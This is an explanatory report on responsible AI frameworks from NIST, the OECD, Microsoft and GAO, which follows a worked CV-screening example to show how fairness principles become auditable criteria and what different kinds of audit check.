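# Responsible AI frameworks: what they require of developers, auditors, users and policymakers, and how compliance is audited

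## What a responsible AI framework is, and what it means to audit compliance with one

A responsible AI framework is a document that sets out how organisations should build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Some frameworks are a single page of principles such as fairness and transparency. Others are standards that a company can be certified against, and a few are laws that carry fines. Governments, standards bodies, companies and charities have all written them, and a company may have to follow several at once. They differ most on who should check that an AI system or its maker is acting responsibly, and what the checker should examine.

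### The wave of principles, 2016 to 2021

Most of the early frameworks were lists of principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) gathered 84 of them and found that 88% had come out after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Most of the rest came from universities, professional societies, charities and international bodies. More than a third came from the United States and Britain, and no African or South American country had issued one on its own.

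The three researchers drew eleven principles from these texts. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Only these five appeared in more than half of the documents, and no principle appeared in all of them. Solidarity was the least common, appearing in six.

Although many documents named the same principles, Jobin and colleagues found that they diverged on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom and what it applied to, and how to put it into practice. Some writers used "fairness" to mean the absence of bias, while others meant respect for diversity, a right to appeal against a decision, or fair access to the technology. Few defined responsibility, and the parties held responsible ranged from developers and designers to "industry". Data protection offices and non-profits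 were the main advocates of audits as a way to achieve transparency, while the private sector mostly proposed technical solutions.

Three international texts gave the principles official standing. An expert group appointed by the European Commission wrote one of them, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which came out in April 2019. It contains seven "key requirements": human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. These are closer to principles than requirements. For example, "Unfair bias must be avoided" states an aim but gives no test for meeting it. The group went further than most by attaching a list of questions to help organisations apply the seven requirements. Organisations tried out the list between June and December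 2019, and the group presented the final version, a self-assessment checklist known as ALTAI, in July 2020. Developers and users of AI systems answer its questions about their own work.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) followed in May. The OECD is a forum of 38 mostly wealthy countries, and its Recommendation pairs five principles for anyone with an active role in an AI system's lifecycle with five recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and preparing workers for change. The OECD's Council revised the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and the principles themselves in May 2024, partly in response to generative AI. Under one of the updates, people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. The Recommendation had 47 adherents in May 2024, including the EU (OECD, 2024).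 Adherence is a political commitment and is not legally binding. In 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' educational, scientific and cultural agency, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which adds areas for policy action, such as data governance, to its values and principles.

By then critics were objecting that principles were too vague to check, and a good deal of later work has been about how to put them into daily practice. Narayanan and Schoeberl (2023), in *A Matrix for Selecting Responsible AI Frameworks*, reviewed about 40 "process frameworks", which set out tasks for an organisation as well as aims. Many did not name an audience, and some that did used phrases as broad as "AI practitioners", so a company has to guess who should do the work. Tools have multiplied as well. According to Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026),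 in *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI held 938 entries in July 2025. Only 24 of these were trust or quality marks, which are labels showing outsiders that a system has met some set of conditions. Lawmakers also took up the principles. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, trace the EU's AI Act of 2024 back to the 2019 expert group's groundwork.

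### From a principle to evidence

A hiring tool shows how much more specific a principle has to become before anyone can check it. A software company builds a program that reads CVs and scores them. An employer buys the program, sets a cut-off, and interviews only applicants who score above it.

The software company is the developer, which EU law calls the "provider". The employer is the user, which EU law calls the "deployer"; the term refers to the organisation rather than the individual recruiter. The applicants are affected persons because the tool helps to decide about them, although they neither built nor chose it. An auditor may examine the developer, the employer or both, and policymakers write the rules. The OECD would similarly count the developer and the employer as "AI actors", who have duties under its principles, and the applicants as "stakeholders", who are owed, for example,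 the information they need to challenge a result.

Suppose the employer wants to show that its screening is fair. Fairness is a principle, which is too general to check on its own. A requirement is more definite because it states who must do or achieve what. In this case, the employer must make sure that the tool does not put women at a disadvantage against men. A control is a specific measure for meeting the requirement. For example, a manager might compare the results for men and women every three months and have the power to suspend the tool.

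The manager then needs a criterion, a yardstick that separates a good result from a bad one. One candidate is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of one group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 200 of the men and 150 of the women score above the cut-off. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.15 ÷ 0.20 = 0.75. If the employer's policy requires at least 0.80, the tool has failed. The evidence for that verdict is the scores, the applicants' recorded sex and the cut-off in force at the time. The manager's dated reports, and any record of what happened after a bad one, are evidence of whether the control operated.

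An auditor could find that one employer's manager did every review on time but the ratio was 0.75 all year, and that another employer had a ratio of 0.90 but no sign that anyone had ever checked it. Which employer is more responsible depends on whether the framework mainly requires good outcomes or a particular way of working, and much of the disagreement between frameworks is about which to require.

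The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides a check for bias into similar steps, each supported by technical standards. The steps are to define "bias" and "fairness" in context, establish what processes the organisation has in place, identify the methods and metrics it uses, and decide what result is acceptable for safe use of the system, including whether some bias is acceptable. Statistics can inform the last decision but cannot settle it, so someone has to choose and defend a threshold, such as 0.80 rather than 0.70 or 0.95.

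The earlier steps also involve choices. If fairness means that applicants can contest a rejection, the requirement might be a human review of every appeal within 30 days, and the evidence would be a file of appeals and replies. An employer could do well on appeals and badly on the impact ratio, and call either result a fairness audit. The ratio also depends on how the employer uses the software. If the employer lowered the cut-off so that 600 men and 540 women passed, the same scores would give a ratio of 0.90. A developer testing the tool before sale cannot know where each customer will set the cut-off or who will apply.

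### What makes a check an audit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes guidance for auditors in many fields, from product quality to environmental management. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far the audit criteria are met. Each of the definition's five parts can vary.

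The object of an audit is what the auditor examines. For the CV tool, it could be the software, the employer's hiring process, or the developer's management system (the policies, roles and procedures it uses to run its AI work). Two audits described as covering the same tool may therefore have little in common.

The criteria are the requirements that the auditor compares the evidence against. ISO allows them to come from laws, published standards, the organisation's own policies and other sources. A company can pass an audit against an undemanding policy that it wrote itself, so a reader learns very little from a pass without knowing the criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, also allows an audit to establish whether a company's statements are accurate.

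Evidence means records, statements of fact and other information that the auditor can verify. Auditors usually gather it from a sample because, as ISO notes, an audit has limited time and resources. An auditor who reads 50 of 2,000 screening decisions may miss a fault that affects only a few applicants.

Auditors should be independent of the activity they audit wherever feasible. ISO accepts that internal auditors in small organisations may not be fully independent, but asks for every effort to remove bias.

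The conclusion is the overall result the auditor reaches after weighing all the findings. Each finding indicates conformity or nonconformity with a criterion. If the criterion is legal, auditors often call this compliance or non-compliance.

Much of what researchers call AI auditing lacks some of these parts. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing whole AI systems, found that over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. More than 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, so the figures reflect a young research field more than the audits that paying clients receive.

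People also use "audit" for several related activities. A model evaluation measures what a system does. For example, someone runs the CV tool on test applications and reports its error rate. That error rate becomes part of an audit only when somebody compares it with a stated criterion. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the broader word "assessment" for any effort, rigorous or informal, to determine the properties of an AI system or company. An impact assessment describes possible effects in advance. Before the employer buys the tool and has its own results to examine, it might set out how the tool could affect equality or privacy in its hiring.

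Certification comes after an audit and is an outside body's statement that an organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is the check on that outside body. The UK government defines a conformity assessment as a demonstration that a product meets the relevant requirements before it goes on the market. The assessment often includes performance testing. The government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* lists all of these separately and matches them to stages in a system's life. It places compliance audits at every stage from scoping to retirement, but bias audits only from development through to live operation, when there are outputs to measure.

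An assessment's label doesn't reliably show what kind of assessment it is. A "bias audit" that reports an impact ratio is really an evaluation if there is no agreement on what ratio is acceptable. The UK government says of assurance in general that "without standards we have advice, not assurance."

### Who carries out the audit

Auditors classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. In an internal, or first-party, audit, the developer's own staff examine the CV tool or the team that built it. In a second-party audit, the examiner is someone with an interest in the developer, most obviously the employer that is its customer. In a third-party audit, the examiner is an outside body with no stake in the result, such as a certification body or a regulator.

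Internal auditors can work before release, while the developers can still change the product. Verma and colleagues report, however, that outsiders do not regard internal audits as independent, partly because organisations conduct them in different ways and rarely publish the results. External audits address some of that distrust, but if they take place only after deployment, the system may already have harmed people.

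Independence is also only one part of assurance, the confidence that an audit's conclusion gives to those who rely on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* ties the level of assurance to an audit's scope, access and methods. A wholly independent auditor who could only submit invented CVs and read the scores could conclude little about how the developer chose its training data. Assurance also depends on records, which is why Verma and colleagues separate auditability from explainability. Even if nobody can explain why the model gave one CV a low score, an auditor can still test the system if the developer and employer have kept the data, logs and documentation.

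### Six approaches, and where they part

Six approaches now offer rival answers to the question of what to check and who should check it.

- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the OECD publish voluntary risk-management frameworks, which give organisations a procedure for finding and reducing risks and largely leave them to check themselves.
- Large developers write standards of their own, such as Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, and rely on internal review to hold product teams to them.
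- ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, and outside bodies certify organisations against it; a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, specifies who may do the certifying, as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes.
- The EU's AI Act treats hiring systems, among others, as high-risk, and makes their providers complete a conformity assessment before sale.
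- New York City's Local Law 144 has since 2023 required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, which concentrate on a single measure, the impact ratio.
- For frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, researchers and some lawmakers want outside auditors to examine the safety and security practices of the whole company.

The CV tool could fall under several of these and pass some while failing others. Supporters of the different approaches disagree about whether anyone can turn a principle like fairness into a test without losing most of what people meant by it. They also disagree about how much an auditor must see, from the tool's outputs alone to its training data and the developer's internal records. When the developer built the model and the employer set the cut-off, it is unclear which should answer for a ratio of 0.75. The company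 under audit often chooses and pays the auditor, which raises doubts about how free the auditor is to report bad news and whether anyone has to act on it.

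## Voluntary risk-management frameworks: NIST and the OECD

Some frameworks give each organisation a method for finding its own risks, deciding which matter most and addressing them, on the view that a single list of tests is unlikely to suit a bank, a hospital and a recruiter. The organisation then chooses the tests and, in most cases, the results it will tolerate. The two main examples are the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST released in January 2023, and the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which the OECD published in February 2026.

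### NIST's four functions

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) follows a 2020 law in which the US Congress called for such a framework. NIST wrote it using workshops and public comments on two drafts, and addressed it to organisations of every size and sector. Like the OECD, NIST calls them "AI actors", and an appendix sorts them by task, from design and testing to procurement and oversight.

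NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: safety; validity and reliability; security and resilience; privacy; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability, so that people can learn how the system works and what its results mean; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST sets no threshold for any of the seven. They overlap heavily with the OECD's 2019 principles.

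NIST adds a way of working towards them, which it calls the Core. The Core has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, each split into categories and subcategories. An unofficial summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, counts 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes something that should be true of the organisation, and a companion Playbook suggests actions to achieve it. NIST warns in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) that the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and need not follow a fixed order.

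Govern covers the whole organisation and every stage of its AI work. One of its subcategories, GOVERN 1.5, calls for "ongoing monitoring and periodic review of the risk management process and its outcomes", with "organizational roles and responsibilities clearly defined". The organisation also has to decide how often to hold the review. To meet this, the employer might write down that the recruitment manager compares the CV tool's results for men and women every three months and that the head of personnel reads the report. Because the process itself also has to be reviewed, someone outside recruitment might check once a year whether the quarterly reviews are catching problems. But an employer that planned a review every three years could also say it had met GOVERN 1.5, since NIST leaves the frequency to the organisation.

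The other three functions apply to particular systems. Under Map, an organisation records what a system is for, what software and data it contains, and whom it could affect. Legal duties are also relevant, and NIST gives the example of design failures that create legal risk in employment by disadvantaging people with disabilities. At this stage, the CV tool's developer might discover that gaps in a work history lower an applicant's score and that illness explains many of these gaps.

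Under the Measure function, which the reference site myctrl.tools reproduces, the organisation chooses metrics for the risks it has mapped. Under MEASURE 1.1, it starts with the most significant risks and documents any that it will not or cannot measure. Under MEASURE 1.3, it involves independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, so a company can follow the framework fully without hiring an outside auditor.

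In the Manage function, the organisation acts on what it has found. It decides which risks to treat first, assigns staff and money, and plans how to respond to incidents and recover from them. Under NIST's framework, it can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk. An employer that found an impact ratio of 0.75 could mitigate the risk by lowering the cut-off score, avoid it by dropping the tool, or accept it and carry on. The choice depends on the employer's "risk tolerance", the amount of risk it is prepared to bear. NIST wants organisations to document how they set their tolerance and to give more oversight to systems where it is low, but does not say what the level should be.

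NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies and sectors through "profiles". The generative AI profile of July 2024 covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It describes 12 risks, including confabulation (false content stated with confidence), leaks of private data, harmful bias, breaches of intellectual property and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The profile suggests over 200 actions, according to *Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, a note from an organisation that commented on the profile. The profile would be relevant to the CV tool if its developer had built it on a language model, because the model might credit an applicant with a degree that isn't on the CV.

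### The NIST framework's status in late 2026

Version 1.0 is still the current text, although NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says a revision is under way. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. It is hard to tell how much the text will change as a result. The fairness characteristic could keep its current wording. The generative AI profile is more likely to change, because two of its 12 risks are information integrity and environmental impacts. NIST is also extending the framework, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

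In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some still use the old term. NIST has renamed its general AI page *Super intelligence*, but the AI Risk Management Framework listed there keeps its name. A NIST bulletin of November 2026, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, uses "SI" throughout and lists the division of responsibilities among model developers, deployers and users as future work.

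The framework isn't binding by itself, but some American states offer a legal defence to companies that use it. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, contained a comparable defence. These provisions give a voluntary document some legal force, but a judge would have to decide what counts as substantial compliance with a set of suggestions, and the answer could change whenever NIST issues a new version.

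### The OECD's six steps and three groups

The OECD's guidance applies the organisation's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises to AI. Those guidelines are voluntary standards on matters such as human rights, labour, the environment and bribery, and governments have committed to promote them. According to the OECD's foreword, an expert group of more than 100 people from governments, companies, trade unions and civil society did the preparatory work for the AI guidance. In the guidance, "due diligence" means the process by which a company identifies, prevents and reduces the harm connected with its business, and accounts for how it does so.

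NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences, which can be good or bad. The OECD counts only harm to people, the environment and society, including harm that a company is tied to through its suppliers and customers. If applicants harmed by an AI hiring system sued the employer, the employer's financial losses would be a risk under NIST's definition, but the OECD's would cover only the harm to the applicants.

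The OECD sorts companies into three groups by what they do.

- Group 1 supplies the inputs to AI systems. It includes data-labelling firms, cloud providers, chip manufacturers and investors.
- Group 2 designs, builds, tests, deploys or operates the systems.
- Group 3 uses them in its own business, and may be a bank, a manufacturer or any other employer.

A company can belong to more than one group. The OECD uses "deploy" to mean making a system available to others, but a "deployer" in EU law belongs in Group 3.

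All three groups follow the same six steps, which the OECD expects them to repeat and carry out at the same time. For each step, the OECD lists related provisions in other frameworks, including NIST's.

| OECD step | What the company does | Related parts of the NIST framework, as listed by the OECD |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Embed | Adopts policies, gives senior managers responsibility, and tells suppliers and customers what it expects | Govern |
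| 2. Identify and assess | Looks for likely harm, studies the worst risks, and works out its own involvement | Govern 1 and 4; Map 1 to 5 |
| 3. Cease, prevent and mitigate | Stops what is causing harm and plans against future harm | Map 1; Manage 1 to 4 |
| 4. Track | Checks whether its measures are working | Measure 1 and 4 |
| 5. Communicate | Publishes its policies, main risks and results | Manage 4 |
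| 6. Remediate | Puts right harm that it caused or contributed to | None |

The actions vary by group. In step 2, a developer keeps an up-to-date register of its AI systems, while a user surveys everywhere its business relies on AI. A company that cannot address all its risks at once ranks them by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches, and whether anyone can undo it. The OECD expects the company to be able to show that its ranking is credible.

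### Causing, contributing and being linked to harm

The OECD bases what a company should do about a harm on how the company is involved in it. In one of the OECD's hypothetical examples, a company trains a chatbot on its subscribers' private data without clearly telling them, and the chatbot leaks the data. Because the company caused the harm, it should stop the harm and repair the damage.

Another company sells software that monitors workers' emails and flags negative remarks about their employer. The buyer, which has reportedly been fined for unlawful union-busting, uses the flags to dismiss workers it believes are organising a union. The seller contributes to the harm because it designed a product likely to be used this way, left out adequate safeguards, and sold it to a customer with that record. If a university obtains the same software for a productivity study but uses it to secretly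 monitor its own staff, the seller has not contributed, because it had no good reason to expect this. Only a substantial contribution counts. A company that makes one should end and remedy its part in the harm, and use its influence over the others involved.

The third company buys labelled medical images from a supplier whose workers are psychologically harmed by viewing them. The company is "directly linked" to this harm through its purchases. It does not have to compensate the workers itself, but it should press the supplier to address the harm, for example by writing conditions into the contract. If it keeps buying and does nothing, it can become a contributor to the harm.

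Step 6 aims to put people back in the position they would have been in without the harm. Remedies include compensation, medical or legal help, an apology, and shutting down the system. The OECD's table of related frameworks for this step is short and doesn't include NIST's framework, the EU AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001. The OECD's claim that its approach fills a gap on remedy is therefore fair, at least by its own comparison.

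The guidance also comes with a complaint process. Governments that follow the Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises run offices called National Contact Points. Any person or organisation can bring a case about a company's conduct anywhere in the world to the office in a country where the company operates or is based. The office offers conciliation or mediation, which goes ahead only if both sides agree. It must issue a final statement and may make recommendations. This is weaker than a court judgment, but it lets affected people have someone outside the company look at their complaint.

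### The case for a method

Supporters of both frameworks value their flexibility most. Reva Schwartz, a NIST scientist, described the Playbook before its release as something for organisations to tailor to their own structure. Its purpose, she said in Washington Technology's *NIST to Release New Playbook for AI Best Practices* (2022), was "to get better at approaching the problem". The OECD similarly calls due diligence "a standard of improvement". A small firm can do less than a large one, and the OECD encourages small firms to share the cost through industry schemes. Neither body has to predict every use of AI, so their methods can still apply when the technology changes.

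*What Companies Need to Know About the OECD's New Guidance* (Bradley, 2026) recommends the guidance as a common starting point for multinationals that face different rules in the EU, the United States and China. The OECD matches the guidance's first step to provisions in 18 other laws and frameworks, so a company can see where work done for one may count towards another. The OECD warns that these matches do not make the frameworks equivalent, and that nobody should treat the guidance as "a blueprint for compliance" with the law.

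The OECD expects companies that build in safeguards early to avoid expensive changes when new laws arrive, and to win customers who ask about AI risk before they buy. This is plausible, but the OECD offers no figures to support it. The stronger argument for early adoption is that a company can start at once, while a legislature may need years to agree on a test.

Voluntary frameworks are flexible, so someone still has to settle the details. The OCC (2026), the US regulator of national banks, gave its examiners their own framework for judging how banks use AI. It includes illustrative risk tiers and controls, and sections on testing, documentation and internal audit.

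### What "aligned with NIST" can mean to an auditor

Neither the NIST nor the OECD framework gives auditors enough criteria to pass or fail an organisation. Both describe what an organisation should have in place, but the organisation decides how much is enough.

Suppose one employer sets a minimum impact ratio of 0.80 for its CV tool and reviews the tool every three months, while another sets a minimum of 0.60 and reviews its tool annually. Both have defined their tolerance, assigned roles and planned their reviews, so both could describe themselves as aligned with NIST, and an auditor could truthfully confirm that each had done what its policy required. But if both tools have a ratio of 0.75, the stricter employer looks worse in the audit because only it has broken its own rule.

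A claim of alignment can still be worth checking if the company makes it specific. The auditor would want to know which version and profile the company used, which subcategories it claims to meet, which of its systems the claim covers, and what tolerance it set. The auditor can then use each answer as a criterion and compare records against it. The documentation questions in NIST's Playbook help with this. One of them concerns who is responsible for the AI's decisions and whether that person knows the system's intended uses and limitations. An auditor could interview the person named to check whether they do.

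Other organisations have tried to supply the missing controls. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AT 100-1* (2025) pairs NIST's text with controls from its own catalogue. It matches the first category of Govern, on effective policies and procedures for AI risk, with a control on publishing cybersecurity and data protection documents. The mapping states that the two "intersect", so a company could fully implement the control and still fall short of what NIST describes. NIST has published a similar comparison with ISO/IEC 42001, the standard a company would use if it wanted certification.

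If a developer describes itself on its website as "aligned with NIST" and gives no details, a customer learns only that the developer claims to use the framework. The phrase cannot mean that NIST has examined or approved the company, because NIST does not certify anyone against the framework. It also does not show that a given system is fair or safe.

### OECD Watch's criticism

OECD Watch, an international network of civil society organisations, spent two years lobbying the OECD for a stronger text and was among the groups that reviewed the guidance. It was disappointed with the result, complaining mainly that the guidance does not list the many harms of AI to human rights, workers, the environment and competition, or give worked examples of them. The OECD says it left the list of risks open so that the guidance would not go out of date, and the guidance does describe several harms in its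 scenarios and boxes. But a company that chooses which risks to consider can overlook inconvenient ones, and a fuller list would make that harder to excuse.

OECD Watch also objects that the guidance includes too little about governments as users of AI, particularly repressive ones. The OECD advises companies to consider leaving places where they cannot respect human rights, and it lists policing and border control among high-risk uses, but it does not directly warn companies about selling AI to repressive governments.

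Finally, the network complains that the OECD only hints at the weaknesses of rival frameworks on remedy and on consulting affected people. This seems slightly harsh, since the OECD states in the introduction that other frameworks cover both subjects less fully. But it doesn't name them, so readers have to find the gaps in the tables.

OECD Watch still recommends the guidance to campaigners. It values the six steps because they cover matters that many parallel laws and standards miss. It also values the guidance for including suppliers and users alongside developers, and for emphasizing consultation with affected people at every step. It suggests civil society groups cite the guidance in complaints and advice to policymakers.

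### The CV-screening tool under each framework

Under NIST's framework, the developer would name someone accountable for the tool, record its purpose, and test it on sample applications. A careful developer would test several cut-offs and give customers the impact ratio for each. Under MEASURE 1.1, it should also document that it cannot measure the ratio among each employer's own applicants. The employer would then measure that ratio itself, compare it with its own risk tolerance, and decide whether to change the cut-off, stop using the tool, or continue as before. The framework would also have both companies record these decisions, but it sets no minimum ratio by which to judge whether 0.75 is too low.

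The OECD's guidance names CV-sorting software as an example of a potentially high-risk use, so neither company could easily justify only a brief review. The developer, in Group 2, should test the tool, consult people it may affect, flag risky sales for further checks, and explain the main factors behind a score clearly enough for an applicant to challenge it. The employer, in Group 3, should ask the developer which risks it found and how it addressed them, test the tool independently where it can, and give applicants a way to complain.

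If the tool unfairly screened out women, the employer would probably have caused the harm, because it set the cut-off and rejected the applicants. Going by the OECD's example of the monitoring software, the developer would have contributed if it knew the scores disadvantaged women and sold the tool without safeguards. The employer might reconsider the rejected applications or pay compensation, and the developer would owe a remedy for its part in the harm. If either company refused and was a multinational, a rejected applicant could take the case to a National Contact Point. NIST's framework has no equivalent procedure.

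## Company standards and internal audit

An organisation that follows NIST's framework still has to write detailed rules for its own engineers. Large developers such as Microsoft have done this in company-wide standards, and they rely mainly on their own staff to check that product teams follow them. The argument for internal audit is that the people who build a system can see everything in it and can still change it.

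*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) argues in detail for auditing AI systems inside the companies that build them. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google. The paper points out that an outside auditor can often only send inputs to a finished model and look at the outputs, because companies tend to treat training data and earlier versions of a model as trade secrets. An internal auditor might trace a bad result back to a gap in the data before release, or advise the company to abandon the product.

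### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard in 2019 and updated it in 2022. It has since redesigned the whole document, with more than 80 employees taking part, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). The current Standard has a Developer Chapter for AI that Microsoft builds and, for the first time, a Deployer Chapter for other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses.

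The Developer Chapter has separate core requirements for models, platforms on which customers build their own systems, and finished applications. Additional "scenario requirements" apply only in particular cases. For example, a chatbot that remembers its users falls under a policy meant to keep them from becoming emotionally entangled with it, and the most capable models must meet the expectations in Microsoft's separate safety framework for frontier AI. The split is meant to let Microsoft add rules for new technology without rewriting the rest.

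The 2022 version of Microsoft's standard is a better guide to how a principle becomes a task, because Microsoft published its individual requirements. It divides six principles into 17 goals, three of which concern fairness (Microsoft, 2022). One of these, Goal F2, covers systems that directly affect who gets resources or opportunities in employment, housing, healthcare and four other fields. These systems should minimise differences in outcomes between groups.

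If Microsoft had built the CV tool, the product team would have had nine things to do under Goal F2:

1. Identify the groups that the tool might disadvantage, including groups defined by a combination of factors, such as older women.
2. Check how well the data represent each group, and collect more to close any gaps.
3. Decide which parts of the tool to test, and with what metrics and data.
4. Set a maximum difference between the rates at which the tool selects people from each group.
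5. Run the test.
6. Reconsider the design, from the training data to the algorithm, to reduce the differences, and consult a lawyer about the trade-offs.
7. Record any "justifiable factors" that account for the differences that remain.
8. Record the results and decide how often to repeat the test.
9. Publish the remaining differences, and the factors behind them, for customers.

This is much more specific than "AI should be fair". An auditor could ask for the maximum difference the team set, the test results and the notice to customers, and would quickly find out if any of them did not exist.

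But the team sets the maximum itself, much as an organisation sets its own risk tolerance under NIST's framework. Microsoft also lets the team choose between an absolute and a relative difference, and this choice can matter even more. If an employer raised the cut-off so far that only 4% of men and 1% of women passed, the gap would shrink from the earlier example's five percentage points to three, but the impact ratio for women would fall from 0.75 to 0.25.

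Goal F2 also allows the team to release a tool that misses its target, but the team must try to narrow the gap, explain what remains and tell customers about it. A customer who reads the notice is still better off than one whose supplier has only claimed to be aligned with NIST.

### Impact assessments and sensitive uses

Under the 2022 text, every AI system also needs an impact assessment. The team completes it early, usually while deciding what the product is for, and the reviewers must approve it before development starts. The team then updates it at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new stage of release.

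In Microsoft's template, the team explains how the system will solve the problem behind each intended use and lists everyone with a stake in that use, along with the benefits and harms each might experience. For the CV tool, the list should include applicants as well as employers, and one obvious harm would be that a well-qualified person never gets an interview.

Some systems go to a central team, the Office of Responsible AI, for a "Sensitive Use" review. The triggers are a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities, a risk of serious physical or psychological injury, and a threat to human rights. The first would probably cover the CV tool. The review can add requirements to those in the Standard. Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 of these cases since 2019, over 450 of them in the year to June 2026.

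Whether such a review counts as an audit in ISO's sense depends largely on how independent the reviewer is. The Office of Responsible AI is separate from the product teams. But for ordinary impact assessments, the 2022 text lets each part of the company name reviewers through its own compliance process and does not specify how independent of the team they must be.

The Deployer Chapter would apply if Microsoft bought the CV tool from another company to screen its own applicants. Staff would first check whether the use was sensitive or fell into a restricted category that Microsoft does not allow. They would then study the developer's documentation, assess the risks of their planned use, and record any remaining risk and their reasons for going ahead. After launch, they would monitor the tool and, where appropriate, report problems to the developer.

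### The internal audit method of Raji and colleagues

A company standard sets rules for product teams. Raji and colleagues designed a procedure in which a separate team of employees checks, before launch, whether a product meets the company's stated principles. They call it SMACTR, after its stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents, which they call "artifacts".

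| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Confirm the product's purpose and the principles that apply, and look for possible harm | An ethical review of the intended use; a social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them, and start listing ways the product could fail | A map of the people involved; an overview of the system; a report on the interviews |
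| Artifact collection | Gather the product team's records and note what is missing | A checklist of documents; model cards and datasheets |
| Testing | Try to make the product fail, starting with the most serious risks | Test results; a chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on changes | An updated risk analysis; a plan for fixing problems; a design history file; the audit report |

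A model card describes how developers built a model, what it is for and how well it works for different groups. A datasheet gives similar information about a dataset, including how its makers collected it. A design history file gathers the records of the whole project so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what. The idea comes from the medical device industry, where American law requires manufacturers to keep procedures that make their design process auditable.

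The paper follows a fictional consulting firm through two projects. One client wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. At the scoping stage, the worst outcome seems to be a disappointed customer. During mapping, the auditors notice that the booth may not work for people who express emotion differently, such as some autistic people, or whose culture has different norms about smiling in photographs. The datasheet then shows that about 78% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. In testing, the detector works less well for some under-represented groups, so the booth may violate the firm's fairness principle. The firm could train the model on more varied faces and leave the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on.

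The other client wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could lead to a child's death. Because the audit takes place before release, the firm may still decide to delay or cancel the project.

Because both clients are invented, they illustrate how the method works but don't show how well it works. The paper doesn't tell technical teams how close a model's performance must be across groups, and the researchers suggest only that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. They also don't cover how a company should choose which systems to audit, so a company could audit the photo booth carefully and still miss problems in the screening tool because nobody had selected it.

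Missing records are another problem, because AI developers often work in quick cycles and write down less than makers of aircraft or medical devices. The researchers allow auditors to write the missing documents afterwards or require the product team to do so. That is probably better than having no record, but a reason reconstructed months after a decision is weaker evidence than a note made at the time.

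### Two guides for auditors

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies on behalf of Congress, published *An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities* (2021) to show auditors and agencies what an examination of AI should cover. It has 31 key practices under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each practice, GAO lists questions to consider and procedures to follow, which usually involve collecting documents, reviewing them and interviewing people. The questions include, in paraphrase:

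- Has the organisation defined how much risk it will tolerate from the system? The auditor collects the risk management plan and interviews managers and suppliers.
- Who chose the performance metrics, and why those? The auditor compares the metrics with the system's goals.
- Does the system work differently for different populations, and what did the organisation do about it? The auditor reviews the results for each group and interviews developers, social scientists and civil liberties advocates.
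- Has the organisation followed its own procedures for human supervision? The auditor examines the procedures and how the work is split between people and the system.

To answer the question about populations, an auditor of the CV tool would compare selection rates for men and women, then check what the manager did after a bad quarter. For monitoring, GAO expects organisations to decide in advance how much incoming data may drift from the training data. This matters for the CV tool because the mix of applicants can change considerably when an employer starts hiring for new jobs or in new places.

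GAO also advises organisations to write access to data, models and parameters into the contract when they buy AI. Without such a clause, the employer's auditor might be unable to examine how the CV tool produces its scores.

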